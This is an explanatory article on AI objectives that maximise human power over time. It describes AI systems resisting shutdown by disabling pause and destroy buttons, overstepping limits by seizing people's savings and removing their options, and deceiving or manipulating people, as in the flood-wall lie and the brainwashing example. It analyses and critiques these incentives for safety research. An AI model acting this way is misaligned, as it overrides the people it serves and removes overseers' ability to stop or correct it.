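# AI systems that suppress present human control to maximise later human empowerment

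## What does it mean for an AI to maximise human power over time?

Human empowerment is a proposed aim for AI systems: to act so that people can bring about more of the outcomes they might want, without first working out which outcome they do want. Roboticists have pursued this idea for more than a decade, and it has drawn wider interest as researchers worry that capable AI will leave people with less and less control over their own affairs. But an AI that maximises people's total power over many years may do so by taking some of it away now, for example by tying up a person's money, narrowing her choices, or refusing to let her pause it. Whether this happens depends on how the AI measures power and adds it up over time.

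### Why raise people's power instead of guessing their goals

The more familiar plan is for an AI to learn what people want and then help them get it. Researchers formalise this plan as an "assistance game", in which the AI starts out unsure of a person's utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) and learns it by interacting with her. This works only if she has such a function and her behaviour reveals it. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham prefer not to rely on either condition. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they point out that human goals change and that the same behaviour can fit several different goals. An AI that widens the range of outcomes within a person's reach does not need to guess which one she wants, since it is likely to be in that range.

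Du and colleagues (2020) tested this with real users in *AvE*. Their assistant made a person's surroundings easier for her to control, so that she could reach her goal herself. An assistant that inferred the person's goal did better when the list of candidate goals was short and correct, but the empowering assistant significantly raised people's success rate when the list was long or wrong. So the evidence favours empowerment mainly for cases where nobody can write down a good list of goals.

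Myers and colleagues (2024) warn in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that their own version of the method may work against the person it serves when pursuing one goal closes off others, as it often does. Someone who wants to put all her savings into a house, for example, will have fewer options once she buys it. They also note that anyone could make the AI minimise people's power by changing one sign in the objective.

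### The AI's power and the person's power

In AI safety, "power" usually refers to a danger. Money, energy and continued operation help with almost any task, so an AI that pursues its objective well will tend to secure them, whatever the objective is. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, cite this tendency as one reason to measure power. Their other reason is the gradual loss of human control as people hand more over to machines.

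An AI that maximises a person's empowerment can behave differently from one that maximises its own. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) shows this with robots. A robot that maximises its own empowerment keeps away from people whose movements it cannot predict, because they disturb its control over its surroundings. A robot that maximises a person's empowerment may move towards trouble to help her. In one simulation, a laser beam that cannot harm the robot bars a person's way. The robot gives her the most empowerment by blocking the beam with its body, though the gain is clear only when she is close enough to walk through.

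Human power and AI power may need different measures. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) studies people who lose control by following an AI's advice. It measures the human's power by what she can still secure for herself, and the AI's power by how far its messages can push the world off the course she would otherwise have taken. The AI's measure rightly counts the capacity to destroy as power.

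However, an AI that aims to increase human power can still become powerful itself. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a robot that does research for a person and reports its findings to her. If only the robot can understand some of the findings, its power may grow more than hers.

### Power as influence: channel capacity

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) gave the first precise measure in *Empowerment*. They began by noting that sugar lets a bacterium live longer and reach more places, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. Players of Othello made a breakthrough when they began to value mobility, the number of moves open to them. But counting the available actions is too crude as a general measure, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have a random result.

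Klyubin and colleagues therefore treated action as communication. A person "sends" a sequence of actions into the world and "receives" what she perceives some steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the largest amount of information that the later perception can carry about the earlier actions:

*empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing the actions A, of the mutual information between A and the later perception S*

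Mutual information is the number of bits that one learns about A, on average, by seeing S. Two lines show the scale:

- A switch reliably turns a lamp on or off: 1 bit.
- Someone cuts the wire, and the lamp stays dark whatever she does: 0 bits.

Empowerment measures what an agent could do. In Salge and Polani's cliff example, an agent that maximises its own empowerment may prefer to stand where it could jump, yet never jump, because the fall would leave it with less control. If its footing is uncertain, it stays a little further from the edge.

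Channel capacity doesn't take a person's goals into account, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that an AI maximising it can leave her unable to reach any of them. Suppose a person holds one of four goals, and an AI can give her either of two interfaces. The first is a board of seven switches that affect nothing she cares about. At each of three steps she can flip one switch or none, which gives her eight choices per step, 512 distinguishable histories, and a capacity of 9 bits. The second interface lets her reach whichever of the four goals she holds, with certainty, but produces only 13 distinguishable histories, or about 3.7 bits. An AI that maximises channel capacity gives her the switches, so she can't reach any of the four goals. They prove this result, and the gap between the two interfaces grows without limit as switches or steps are added.

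### Power as the ability to reach goals

Heitzig and Potham put goals back in, without asking which goal a person actually has. A goal, for them, is a set of states of the world in which it counts as attained: "she lives by the sea" is the set of all states in which she lives by the sea. For every goal in a wide family, the AI works out how likely she would be to reach it if she tried. That likelihood is her capability, C. It follows a simple recursion:

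- C = 1 if the goal already holds.
- C = 0 if everything has come to an end and the goal does not hold.
- Otherwise C = gamma_h × the average value of C in the states that may come next.

The number gamma_h lies between 0 and 1 and makes slow routes to a goal count for less than quick ones. With gamma_h at 0.9, a goal that she is sure to reach in two steps has C = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If that route succeeds only half the time and she has no other route, C is 0.405. The average covers what the AI may do, as well as chance and other people's actions, so the AI lowers C by blocking her route and raises it by clearing the way. Heitzig and Potham derive the general shape of this rule from six axioms, but they call the specific formula a pragmatic choice, the simplest one that fits.

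Individual power, I, gathers the capabilities for all her possible goals into one number:

*I = log₂ of the sum, over all goals, of C to the power zeta*

Suppose a person can choose any of eight different goals and be certain of reaching it. Ignoring the small discount for delay, each C is 1, the sum is 8, and I = log₂ 8 = 3 bits. (With every goal one step away and gamma_h at 0.99, she has 2.97 bits.) Each further bit doubles the number of outcomes she can be sure of reaching, so 1 bit means two outcomes and 4 bits mean sixteen. At 0 bits, she gets the same outcome whatever she does.

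The exponent zeta, which must exceed 1, gives more weight to reliable outcomes. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. If each of the eight attempts then succeeds only half the time, each goal contributes a quarter, the sum is 2, and she has 1 bit where she had 3. The logarithm makes power from unrelated choices add up. Eight sure outcomes at home and four unrelated ones at work make 32 combinations, or 5 bits, which is the sum of 3 bits at home and 2 at work. Heitzig and Potham prove that no other form of the formula satisfies their seven axioms, which include this additivity.

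Because C is based on a model of how a person would really behave, giving her more options can mean less power. Suppose she is twenty times as likely to pick the option she needs as any one of the wrong ones. With zeta at 2, her power under the formula is about 2.4 bits when the menu has nineteen options, the number that gives her the most power, and about 1.5 bits when it has a hundred. Channel capacity, by contrast, would rise with every added option.

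The two measures tend to move together. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared channel capacity with a score that rises and falls with I in a thousand random environments of fifty states each. The two rankings of the states had an average correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean identical order. The environments were designed to contain no useless switches, so this figure overstates the agreement. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that either measure is, by itself, a safe objective for an AI. Heitzig and Potham ask for independent attempts to break their own approach, partly because an inaccurate model of people or a family of goals chosen for convenience would credit people with power they don't have.

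With more than one person, a further formula gives present aggregate power, P:

*P = −log₂ of the sum, over all people, of 2 to the power (−xi × I)*

The parameter xi is positive and sets how strongly the formula protects the least powerful. For a single person, P is xi × I. With xi at 1, two people who have 3 bits each give P = 2. If one has 5 bits and the other 1, the total is still 6 bits, but P falls to about 0.9. In the equal case, P is lower than either person's own 3 bits because it falls as total lost power rises, and each person who is less than all-powerful adds to that total. Heitzig and Potham prove a strong guarantee that follows from this formula. At xi = 1, if two people have 1 bit each, taking the last bit from one of them lowers P however much power the other gains. At xi = 2, even three others who start with 1 bit each and gain without limit cannot make up for that loss.

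That protects one person against another at a given moment. It does nothing to protect a person's present against her own future.

### From a power path to a single number

Power over many periods forms a sequence, here called a power path, such as 3 bits this year, 3 bits next year, and so on. A long-horizon power objective instructs an AI to maximise some total of power over that sequence. Someone must first choose an aggregation rule, the formula that turns a path into one number. The simplest rule adds up the bits. Heitzig and Potham's rule uses a parameter, eta, to give extra weight to periods of low power. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they already listed limiting trades of power across time as one of their design aims, but in 2026 they still list a redistribution of power between points in time among the effects that their objective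 may have.

An intertemporal power trade lowers people's power in some periods to give them more in later ones. Two AIs that measure power the same way and predict the same futures can still disagree about whether to make such a trade, because they combine power across periods differently.

Nearly every aggregation rule contains a discount factor, gamma, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of each successive period. At gamma = 0.9, the present period has a weight of 1, the next 0.9, the one after that 0.81, and a period ten steps ahead about 0.35. The weights over all periods add up to 10, so a constant level of power kept forever counts as much as ten periods at full weight. At gamma = 0.99, a period ten steps ahead still has a weight of about 0.90, and the weights add up to 100. Without discounting, any path that keeps some fixed amount of power forever has an infinite total,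 so totals cannot be used to rank such paths. The objective can also have a horizon, a number of future periods after which nothing counts.

The person's discount factor, gamma_h, determines how much less a goal is worth to her if she has to wait for it. The AI's discount factor, gamma, determines how much her power next year counts for the AI today. A designer can set the two independently.

### Three cases

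Three invented cases illustrate the trade. Each concerns one person, with xi at 1, so P and I are the same number of bits. A period can be thought of as a year. All the paths are certain, so the cases leave out how an AI should weigh futures that may not happen.

In the **investment case**, a woman has 3 bits of power, meaning she can choose among eight things to do with her year, and she would keep this power forever if the AI did not intervene. The AI takes over her savings and time without asking her, which leaves her with 1 bit (two options) for five years. After that, she has 4 bits (sixteen options) forever.

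In the **danger case** she also has eight options, but she will lose them after 20 years, for example because her farm's well will run dry. If the AI leaves her alone, she has 3 bits for 20 years and then 0 for ever. If it restricts her now, perhaps by rationing the water, she has 1 bit for 5 years and then 3 bits for ever. In the long run, the restriction preserves the options she has today without adding any.

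The **consent case** has the same numbers as the investment case, but she asked for the restriction, as people do when they lock money away for a fixed term, and she can cancel it.

| Case | If the AI leaves her alone | If the AI restricts her | Her part in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 3 bits for ever | 1 bit for 5 periods, then 4 for ever | Nobody asked her |
| Danger | 3 bits for 20 periods, then 0 for ever | 1 bit for 5 periods, then 3 for ever | Left open |
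| Consent | 3 bits for ever | 1 bit for 5 periods, then 4 for ever | She asked, and can cancel |

The bits in these paths measure what she can bring about within the period itself. This matters because C looks ahead. Suppose her goals had no dates, and she were scored during the five restricted years on the sixteen outcomes available to her at the end. With gamma_h at 0.99 and zeta at 2, she would have about 3.9 bits on the day the restriction began, more than the 3 she had while free. The restriction would count only as a short delay, so an AI using this measure would register almost no loss. Including goals with dates, such as "she spends this year by the sea", makes the measure reflect the loss.

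Every remedy examined later, whether it discounts the future, evens out power over time or guarantees a minimum in each period, has to work in all three cases. A rule strict enough to stop the AI in the investment case may also stop it from saving the farm, or from doing what she asked.

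## When does the objective favour taking control away now?

An AI that maximises a person's total power over the years will lower it now whenever the later gain, after discounting, is larger than the loss. The simplest total is the plain discounted sum, which multiplies the bits of power in each period by that period's weight and adds the results. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, call it "the standard discounted objective" and train simulated assistants on a version cut off after a fixed number of steps. Heitzig and Potham set eight axioms for how power should add up over time, which allow only three formulas, including the plain sum. They choose another of the three because they want the AI to smooth out power over time.

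### The break-even condition

Suppose the AI takes D bits from a person for n periods, starting now, and afterwards she has g bits more than she would have had, for ever. The n lean periods have a combined weight of (1 − gamma^n) / (1 − gamma), and all the later ones together weigh gamma^n / (1 − gamma). Multiply each weight by the bits at stake, drop the divisor that both sides share, and the trade raises the total when:

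*gamma^n × g > (1 − gamma^n) × D*

The condition is ordinary arithmetic, and the figures below apply it to invented cases. Nobody has measured these numbers in a real system.

The table gives the permanent gain, in bits, that makes up for each bit lost.

| Length of the restriction | gamma = 0.99 | gamma = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 5 periods | 0.052 | 0.005 |
| 10 periods | 0.106 | 0.010 |
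| 20 periods | 0.223 | 0.020 |
| 50 periods | 0.653 | 0.051 |

The column for gamma = 0.99 uses the value that Heitzig and Potham chose for their 2025 experiment with a simulated robot. In its first row, an AI would take 1 bit from a woman for a year if she then permanently gained about 0.01 bit. If she has eight options, she loses four of them for the year and then permanently gains roughly the equivalent of a ninth option that works slightly less than one time in four.

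In the investment case, she loses 2 bits in each of the first five periods, which together weigh about 4.9, so the loss is about 9.8. She then gains 1 bit in every later period, and these together weigh about 95.1. The restricted path scores about 385 and the free one 300, so the AI takes over her savings. It would still do so if the restriction lasted 40 years, but not 41.

The danger case starts with the same loss of 9.8. The two paths are equal for the next fifteen years, and after that she has 3 bits instead of none, a gain of about 245. The totals are 290 with the restriction and 55 without it. The AI would ration the water even if the rationing could never end, since 1 bit for ever scores 100, which is still more than 55.

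The consent case scores the same as the investment case because her request adds nothing to the total. Her right to cancel counts only as a risk. If she cancels after two years and goes back to 3 bits, the total is 296, about 89 less than if she continues. The AI therefore has a reason to make cancelling difficult.

### Why small gains are enough

At gamma = 0.99, the present period holds one hundredth of the total weight, and at 0.999 one thousandth. Later periods hold the rest. For any loss, any finite restriction and any permanent gain, however small, there is a value of gamma below 1 above which the AI makes the trade. Lowering gamma can reverse the AI's choice in the investment case, but doing so has drawbacks of its own.

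In the worked cases, the gain outweighs the present loss so easily because it lasts for ever. If the gain ends after m periods, then as gamma approaches 1 the condition becomes m × g > n × D. Losing two bits for five years would then require a total gain of more than ten bit-years.

One well-known argument for empowerment needs a discount factor (gamma) close to 1. Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) holds that almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more power, so an AI that maximises a person's power will follow nearly the same plan as one that knows her real values. He claims this only in the limit as gamma goes to 1, and only for a wide class of values. The argument is therefore strongest when the AI gives the least weight to her present. Cannell accepts that in the short run, maximising her power differs from doing what she wants, and proposes that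 the AI use learned human values there, which is why his title includes "almost".

Requiring a minimum total instead of maximising it does not help much. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI could work on ordinary tasks as long as it expects long-run human power to stay at least as high as if the present level continued. With plain sums, a constant 3 bits scores 300, which the investment case easily exceeds.

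### Taking resources to invest them

Investment is the simplest case of trading present power for future power. The AI ties up a woman's savings, land or working hours, which reduces her power now, and the returns are meant to give her more options later.

Cannell agreed, when asked, that a long-term view favours saving over spending. He wrote that an AI that only maximises a person's power would always have her keep $100 rather than spend it on a meal. One commenter replied that with a distant enough cut-off, such an AI would never let anyone spend anything.

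The arithmetic supports the commenter to a surprising degree. Suppose that after the first five years the AI finds another investment on the same terms, five more years at 1 bit in return for one extra bit afterwards, and that it can always find another. Each time, the AI again gives the present one hundredth of the total weight. Going from 4 bits to 5 loses 14.7 and gains 95.1, so it accepts. It stops only when she is due 21 bits, because another round would lose about 98, more than the 95.1 it would gain. By then, she has spent 90 years with two options a year, and she now has about two million. No real investment would keep giving the same return, but the AI could keep her waiting for a lifetime without any bad intention.

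In the meantime, the AI may hold the resources itself. Cannell expects that such an AI would at first work on improving its own abilities, because the returns would be greatest there. The AI's power would rise during this period, and people's power would rise only later, when the AI used those abilities to benefit them.

### Removing choices that might do lasting harm

When a person has an option that could cause a permanent loss, the AI estimates the chance of that loss and takes the option away. She loses a little power now but, in expectation, keeps a great deal later. The same reasoning applies in the danger case and to much smaller risks.

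Suppose a woman with 3 bits could also go climbing this year. That would add 1 bit, but the climb might kill her, and she would then lose 3 bits in every later year, a discounted total of 297 at gamma = 0.99. An AI that maximises the sum would stop her from climbing if it put her chance of dying above about 1 in 300. At gamma = 0.999, the limit is about 1 in 3,000. Many people accept higher risks for things they care about.

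Heitzig and Potham hypothesise, without formal analysis, that an AI with their objective would weigh the same two quantities. They expect it to give a person the means to harm herself only if it believed that she most probably wouldn't, and to be even stricter about the means to harm others. A person denied the means to harm herself is also the one whose future is protected, whereas denying someone the means to harm others protects other people, which most legal systems also require in some cases.

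The hardest case comes from the comments on Cannell's essay, where JenniferRM asked what the AI would do if, after five hundred good years, she decided to die. Death would permanently reduce her power to zero, so an AI that maximises her power would always try to stop her. Cannell agreed and counted this in favour of the objective, because he thought nearly everyone who wants to die would rather end the suffering and live, if that were possible. He may well be right about most suicides, but JenniferRM's objection also applies to smaller losses of power. If she would have to overpower or bargain with the AI to give up all her power, she would probably have to do the same to give up a little of it. Another commenter gave two examples of people giving up some power: a tourist who goes down in a submarine and a protester who has herself tied to a tree.

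An AI can be overprotective because it plans too few steps ahead. Cannell describes an experiment in which an assistant with a short planning horizon blocked a companion from entering a narrow tunnel, where the companion would have had few moves. With a longer horizon, the assistant stepped aside because the tunnel led somewhere better. Cannell also blames short planning for the behaviour of the flight assistant in Du and colleagues' experiments, which overrode the pilot and kept the craft hovering when empowerment was given too much weight. He thinks the assistant would have learned to land if the game had limited fuel and the pilot's life had continued after landing.

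### Keeping people from switching the AI off

An AI that helps people adds to their power. They lose that help while the AI is paused, and they lose it permanently if they shut the AI down for good. If the AI disables its off switch, people lose the ability to stop it but keep the power its help will bring.

Suppose the help is worth 1 bit a year, and so is the switch, because it offers two outcomes. Leaving the switch working for one more year is worth 1 bit. If the woman uses it, she loses 1 bit in every later year, or 99 bits in all. So by the break-even condition, the AI disables the switch once it estimates more than about a 1 per cent chance that she will use it this year. Heitzig and Potham prove a related result for a simple model with separate pause and destroy buttons.

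Taking control away may hurt some people and benefit others. Someone the AI has harmed would want the off switch most, while everyone who depends on its help would be better off if nobody could reach it.

Cannell argues that an AI that truly seeks a person's empowerment will want to give her power over itself too, since that is among the most useful powers she could have. He adds that people need to be able to correct an AI only if it starts out with the wrong objective. His argument is plausible about the end of the process, but the discounted sum falls only a little if she gets that power a few years late. At gamma = 0.99, a five-year delay in getting 1 bit lowers the sum by about 4.9 out of a possible 100, and a small lasting gain would make up for that. The early years are also when people would find out whether the objective was wrong.

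### Shaping what people want or believe

A commenter on Cannell's essay compared two cases. In the first, the AI spends Monday gathering resources for someone and gives them to her on Tuesday to use for the rest of her life. In the second, it spends Monday brainwashing her to be hungrier for power, and from Tuesday on she is better at getting resources for the rest of her life. If both raise her power by the same number of bits, her power follows the same path over time and adds up to the same total. Cannell replied that an AI far more capable than people would find it easier to make the wealth itself than to turn her into someone who could. That may be true, but an AI that maximises the total would still brainwash her whenever that was easier.

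The woman loses the power to live by the wishes she had on Monday, and the gain goes to the person she becomes, who no longer has them. Cannell argues that the AI has no reason to change her long-term aims, since power serves any of them, but he concedes that it may want to change how patient she is, to match its own discount rate. This matters for the consent case because once the AI has made her as patient as itself, she will ask for the restriction, and the investment case will look like something she requested.

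Heitzig and Potham think, again without formal analysis, that their AI might give people false beliefs about one another when doing so would let everyone achieve more. Suppose a town needs a flood wall, but each person will help build it only if she expects most others to. If the AI overstates how many have volunteered, people join in and build the wall. By the AI's measure, nobody has lost power, because everyone can now reach more goals. The townspeople have lost the chance to decide on true information, but this lowers the measure only if it keeps them from reaching some goal. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty that grows with the gap between what people believe about each other and how they actually behave.

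### When one person loses and another gains

The woman who waits 90 years for her two million options probably won't live to use them. That need not stop an AI from restricting her if it adds up power in the order Heitzig and Potham use. They first combine the power of everyone alive in a period into one number and then add up the periods, so the total doesn't depend on whether the people who are powerful later are the same people who were restricted earlier.

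Suppose the woman in the investment case dies at the end of the five years and her daughter, who takes her place, has the 4 bits. The power path is unchanged and still scores 385 against 300, although the woman loses 9.8 and gains nothing later.

In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham also describe the opposite order, which first adds up each person's power over her own life and then combines the lives with strong protection for the worse off. With plain sums for each life and the protection parameter xi at 1, the woman's lifetime total falls from about 14.7 to 4.9, and no gain to the daughter, however large, can make up for that, so the AI would leave the savings alone. Heitzig and Potham nevertheless prefer to combine people first, largely for practical reasons. Combining people first gives a figure for humanity's power at any moment, which they can compare across generations. It also fits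 standard methods for training AI and matches common practice in the economics of growth and climate. They leave open which order treats people better.

Maximising one person's power can also reduce another's within the same period. Yang and colleagues placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five board with walls and movable boxes, and trained the assistant to maximise only the user's power. They tested four kinds of assistant, each on 100 random boards. Depending on its abilities, the trained assistant left the bystander with less power than a randomly moving assistant did on 27 to 56 per cent of the boards. For assistants that inferred the user's goal instead of maximising the user's power, the range was 49 to 96 per cent. On one board the bystander starts boxed into a corner, and the assistant never moves the box because the user has no reason to go there.

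When Yang and colleagues trained the assistant on the sum of both people's power, the bystander's power rose in 52 per cent of the layouts where the first assistant had lowered it, and did not change significantly in the others. The user reached fewer goals as a result. Counting the person who had been left out thus solved much of the problem, but in the investment case the AI already counts the person affected.

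### The AI does what it was told

An AI might take control of people's savings and switches to gain power for itself while claiming to act for their later benefit. Early on, it would be hard to distinguish from an AI that sincerely maximises people's long-term power. Cannell expects the two AIs' plans to diverge only later, because both need resources before they can do anything else. How long an AI holds power doesn't distinguish them either. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that AIs with long-term aims are more likely to keep power for a very long time, and short-sighted ones to give it up once they are done with it. But the sincere AI also has a long-term aim, and in the 90-year example it would hold the person's resources for most of a century.

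To detect an AI that pretends, Cannell recommends testing it in a simulated world and examining its inner workings to see what it really aims at. But an AI that sincerely maximises later empowerment would pass both tests, and might even tell the woman in the investment case its plan, with the figures. Only changing its objective or limiting what it may do would protect her savings.

People can also lose power without any AI aiming at it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how people and institutions hand decisions to automated systems that seem more reliable. Each step may be reasonable, but together they weaken the institutions through which people could challenge a decision or change course. This happens without anyone working out whether the loss is worth it, whereas an AI that makes an intertemporal power trade reduces people's control now because it calculates that their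 total power over time will be higher.

The same paper uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only for cases in which people lose their influence and have no realistic way of getting it back. A finite interruption of control does not qualify, so neither the investment case nor a 40-year restriction counts, provided that the AI does hand back control. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether moving power between points in time is a fault, since their AI would do it only when it increases total human power, as they measure it.

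## Have AI systems been seen to do this?

No published report appears to describe a deployed AI system that restricted people's control in order to give them more power later. The evidence so far is indirect. Researchers have worked out what an idealised robot would do about its own off switch, trained assistants in small simulated worlds, and trained a language model to leave decisions to programmers. None of these studies gave an AI the choice in the investment case, where a person loses power for some years and then has more forever.

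The closest experimental example is probably Du and colleagues' hovering flight assistant, which took a choice away from the pilot to keep her options open. But by the assistant's own measure, her power stayed high throughout, so it did not trade a present loss for a later gain.

### Disabling the off switch

The most detailed prediction is Proposition 10 in the 2026 paper by Heitzig and Potham. A robot helps one woman, who has y bits of power with its help and only x bits without it. She may have a pause button, which turns the robot off or back on, and a destroy button, which ends its help for good. Each working button adds 1 bit, because it gives her a yes-or-no choice that doesn't depend on anything else she does. The robot decides which buttons work. In any period, it expects her to pause it or leave it paused with probability p, and to destroy it with probability q.

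Heitzig and Potham's rule for adding up power over time charges a cost for each period, and the cost is higher when she has less power. Write c(b) for the cost of a period in which she has b bits. The robot then compares three totals:

- If neither button works, *W0 = −c(y) / (1 − gamma)*
- If only the pause button works, *W1 = −[(1 − gamma × p) × c(y + 1) + gamma × p × c(x + 1)] / (1 − gamma)*
- If both buttons work, *W2 = −[(1 − gamma × p) × c(y + 2) + gamma × p × c(x + 2) + gamma × q × c(x) / (1 − gamma)] / (1 − gamma × (1 − q))*

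All three totals are negative, and the robot chooses the one closest to zero. A working pause button makes the ordinary periods less negative, because the human has an extra bit, but it adds some more negative periods in which the robot is off. A working destroy button gives her another bit but adds the risk that she will have only x bits forever.

Heitzig and Potham conclude that for most values the robot disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working, but that it disables the pause button too if she is likely to use it or if the robot's help is worth a lot. In their simulation with y = 100, x = 90 and gamma = 0.99, the robot disabled the destroy button unless q was negligible, and it left the pause button working only while p was below about 1 in 11.

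That last figure depends on the formula for the cost, and the proof uses a different formula from the rest of the paper. In the paper's equation for long-term power, the cost is 2 to the power (−xi × eta × b), so with xi and eta at 1, each lost bit doubles it. In the proof, the cost is b to the power (−xi × eta), which is 1/b at the same settings. The cost of a period at 90 bits is therefore 11 per cent higher than that of a period at 100 bits under the proof's formula, but 1,024 times as high under the equation.

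If the robot follows the equation, it leaves the pause button working only when:

*gamma × p × (2^(y − x) − 1) < 1*

If the help is worth 10 bits, p then has to be below about 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 11. The mismatch probably comes from Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper on an earlier version of the same model. In that version, x and y are numbers of goals, so 1/b is the right formula, and each button adds one goal to the list. In the 2026 version, each button adds one bit, which doubles the list.

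For gamma = 0.99, the table shows the highest per-period chance of a pause at which the robot leaves the pause button working. The middle column uses Heitzig and Potham's approximation for large x and y, gamma × p × (y − x) < 1, which is also the condition a plain sum of bits would give. The right-hand column uses their equation with xi and eta set to 1.

| What the robot's help is worth | Approximation in the proof | Equation for long-term power |
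|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | any chance | any chance |
| 2 bits | 51% | 34% |
| 3 bits | 34% | 14% |
| 5 bits | 20% | 3.3% |
| 10 bits | 10% | 0.1% |

Heitzig and Potham's general conclusion still holds after the correction, but the robot becomes much less tolerant of pauses as its help becomes more valuable. A robot that doubles what a person can do never disables the pause button, but one that multiplies her abilities a thousandfold disables it if she would use it even 1 per cent of the time. This is worrying because people have the most reason to want a working pause button on the most capable AI.

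The long horizon matters most for the destroy button. Suppose the robot's help is worth 1 bit and the woman never pauses it. By the equation, the robot leaves the destroy button working only if the chance that she presses it in a given period is below about 1 in 600. At gamma = 0.999, the limit is about 1 in 6,000. The limit for the pause button hardly changes between these two values of gamma, because a pause reduces her power only while it lasts. So only disabling the destroy button really trades present power for future power, since she gives up one bit from today onwards to avoid losing the robot's help later.

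Another figure in the 2025 paper needs correcting. In its example, a woman can reach 100 goals with the robot's help, and each period there is a 1 per cent chance that she pauses it and a 1 per cent chance that she destroys it. Heitzig and Potham report that the robot would disable both buttons only if she could reach about one goal without it. But their formula for this threshold leaves out the chance that she destroys the robot while it is running. With that chance included, the robot disables both buttons if she could reach fewer than about 49 goals without it, which means it only has to roughly double what she can do.

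All these results assume that the robot is right about how much it helps. The values of x and y are fixed, and the woman presses the buttons with fixed probabilities, whatever the robot does. In practice, people would mostly want to stop an AI because it was doing something wrong, so a button press would be evidence that its help was worth less than it had calculated. The model leaves this out. It also assumes that the robot always takes the action it calculates to be best. Heitzig and Potham recommend a softer rule under which the robot usually takes the better action, so it would sometimes leave a button working that the strict robot would disable.

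Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that refusing to be paused is undesirable, just as they aren't sure about moving power between points in time.

### Withholding a pill, questioning an order, keeping the switches

The 2025 paper works through a few other small models, and in one of them the robot takes away a dangerous option. A woman who is awake can reach x goals, and the robot can give her a pill that would put her into a permanent coma, in which she could reach only one. Having the pill adds a little to her power, worth v goals, where v is between 0 and 1. For large x, the robot lets her have the pill only if the chance that she takes it in a given period is below roughly:

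*(1 − gamma) / gamma × v / x²*

With 100 goals and gamma at 0.99, the limit is at most about one in a million. If she already has the pill and the chance is above that limit, the robot takes the pill away.

Few people would object to a robot withholding this pill, but the same formula applies to any option that adds little to a person's power and might permanently reduce her to one goal. The robot offers such an option only if the chance that she will take it is below a limit, which falls with the square of the number of goals she has. A woman with 1,000 goals would have to be a hundred times less likely to take the pill than a woman with 100. So the more a person has to lose, the less risk the robot allows her to take, even though she may be better placed than most to judge it.

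The robot can also delay carrying out an order. In Proposition 8 of the 2026 paper, a person wants the robot to do either A or B, and she may make a mistake each time she gives or confirms an order. If she is wrong one time in ten and her discount factor is 0.99, her capability is about 0.89 when the robot obeys at once and about 0.96 when it asks her to confirm once. Asking twice would lower it slightly, so the robot asks once. This result assumes that the robot's objective includes only her present power. Heitzig and Potham argue in 2025 that a robot whose objective also includes her later power would ask more often, because she keeps both options until it acts. She has to wait longer, but the robot eventually does what she ordered, because she would have no power over A and B if it never obeyed.

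In the 2025 paper's model of hoarding, a robot opens a series of boxes, each containing switches that control different parts of the world. The woman can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches, and only the robot can read the rest. The robot gives her the switches she can use and keeps the others, because handing those over would delay the next box. It ends up with more power than she has, although she has lost nothing.

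Heitzig and Potham then change one detail, so that the next box becomes available only after the robot has flipped all the switches it kept. The robot now flips them because the next box will give her more switches, even though it has no information about how she wants those parts of the world to be. This comes close to an intertemporal power trade, but she already had no control over those parts of the world. She therefore loses nothing by the robot's measure, although she may have to live with the changes.

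### A robot that fetches a key

Heitzig and Potham also tested their 2025 objective in a simulation. A robot and one simulated human share a small grid of squares, and a locked door separates the human from a green square she wants to reach. The robot isn't told which square she wants, so it treats every open square as a possible goal. She can't open the door herself, but the robot can fetch the key.

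The robot first learned how the human would move towards each possible goal. It then learned its own behaviour by trial and error, with her power as its only reward. Heitzig and Potham set gamma at 0.99 and eta at 1.1, which gives a mild preference for power spread evenly over time. They trained the robot five times from different random starting points. In all five runs it picked up the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way so that she could pass.

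The last step is the most interesting because a robot rewarded only for opening doors would have no reason to step aside. The experiment shows that an AI can learn to help someone without being told what she wants, at least on a small map with one person.

The runs couldn't show whether the AI would restrict the human for her later benefit, because the map never included that choice. She starts behind a locked door, and fetching the key doesn't reduce the number of squares she can reach, except perhaps when the robot briefly stands in her path. Her power stays level and then rises. Any robot patient enough to fetch the key would behave the same way, whether it simply summed her power over time or strongly preferred to keep it even, so the runs don't test the value of eta.

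A map that did test this would need to include a temporary loss of control for the human. For example, the robot might have to lock her into one room for some steps to reach a key that opens five others. By varying the number of steps and rooms, an experimenter could check whether a trained robot switches from leaving her alone to locking her in at the calculated point.

### One person's gain as another's loss

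*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduced Disempower-Grid, a set of test environments that includes boards where helping a user often reduced a bystander's power. The bystander could also end up reaching significantly fewer goals.

Yang and colleagues measured power by simulating many possible futures three steps ahead and estimating how much the person's actions affected the outcome. The table groups the results in the later version of their paper by what the assistant could do. Each figure is the share of boards on which the bystander had less power with the trained assistant than with one that moved at random.

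| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's power | Trained to help with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the board | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two kinds of training is small enough to be chance in the first two rows, but clearly too large to be chance in the last two, where the assistant is more capable. So greater ability made the choice of objective matter more, but didn't in itself make the assistant more harmful.

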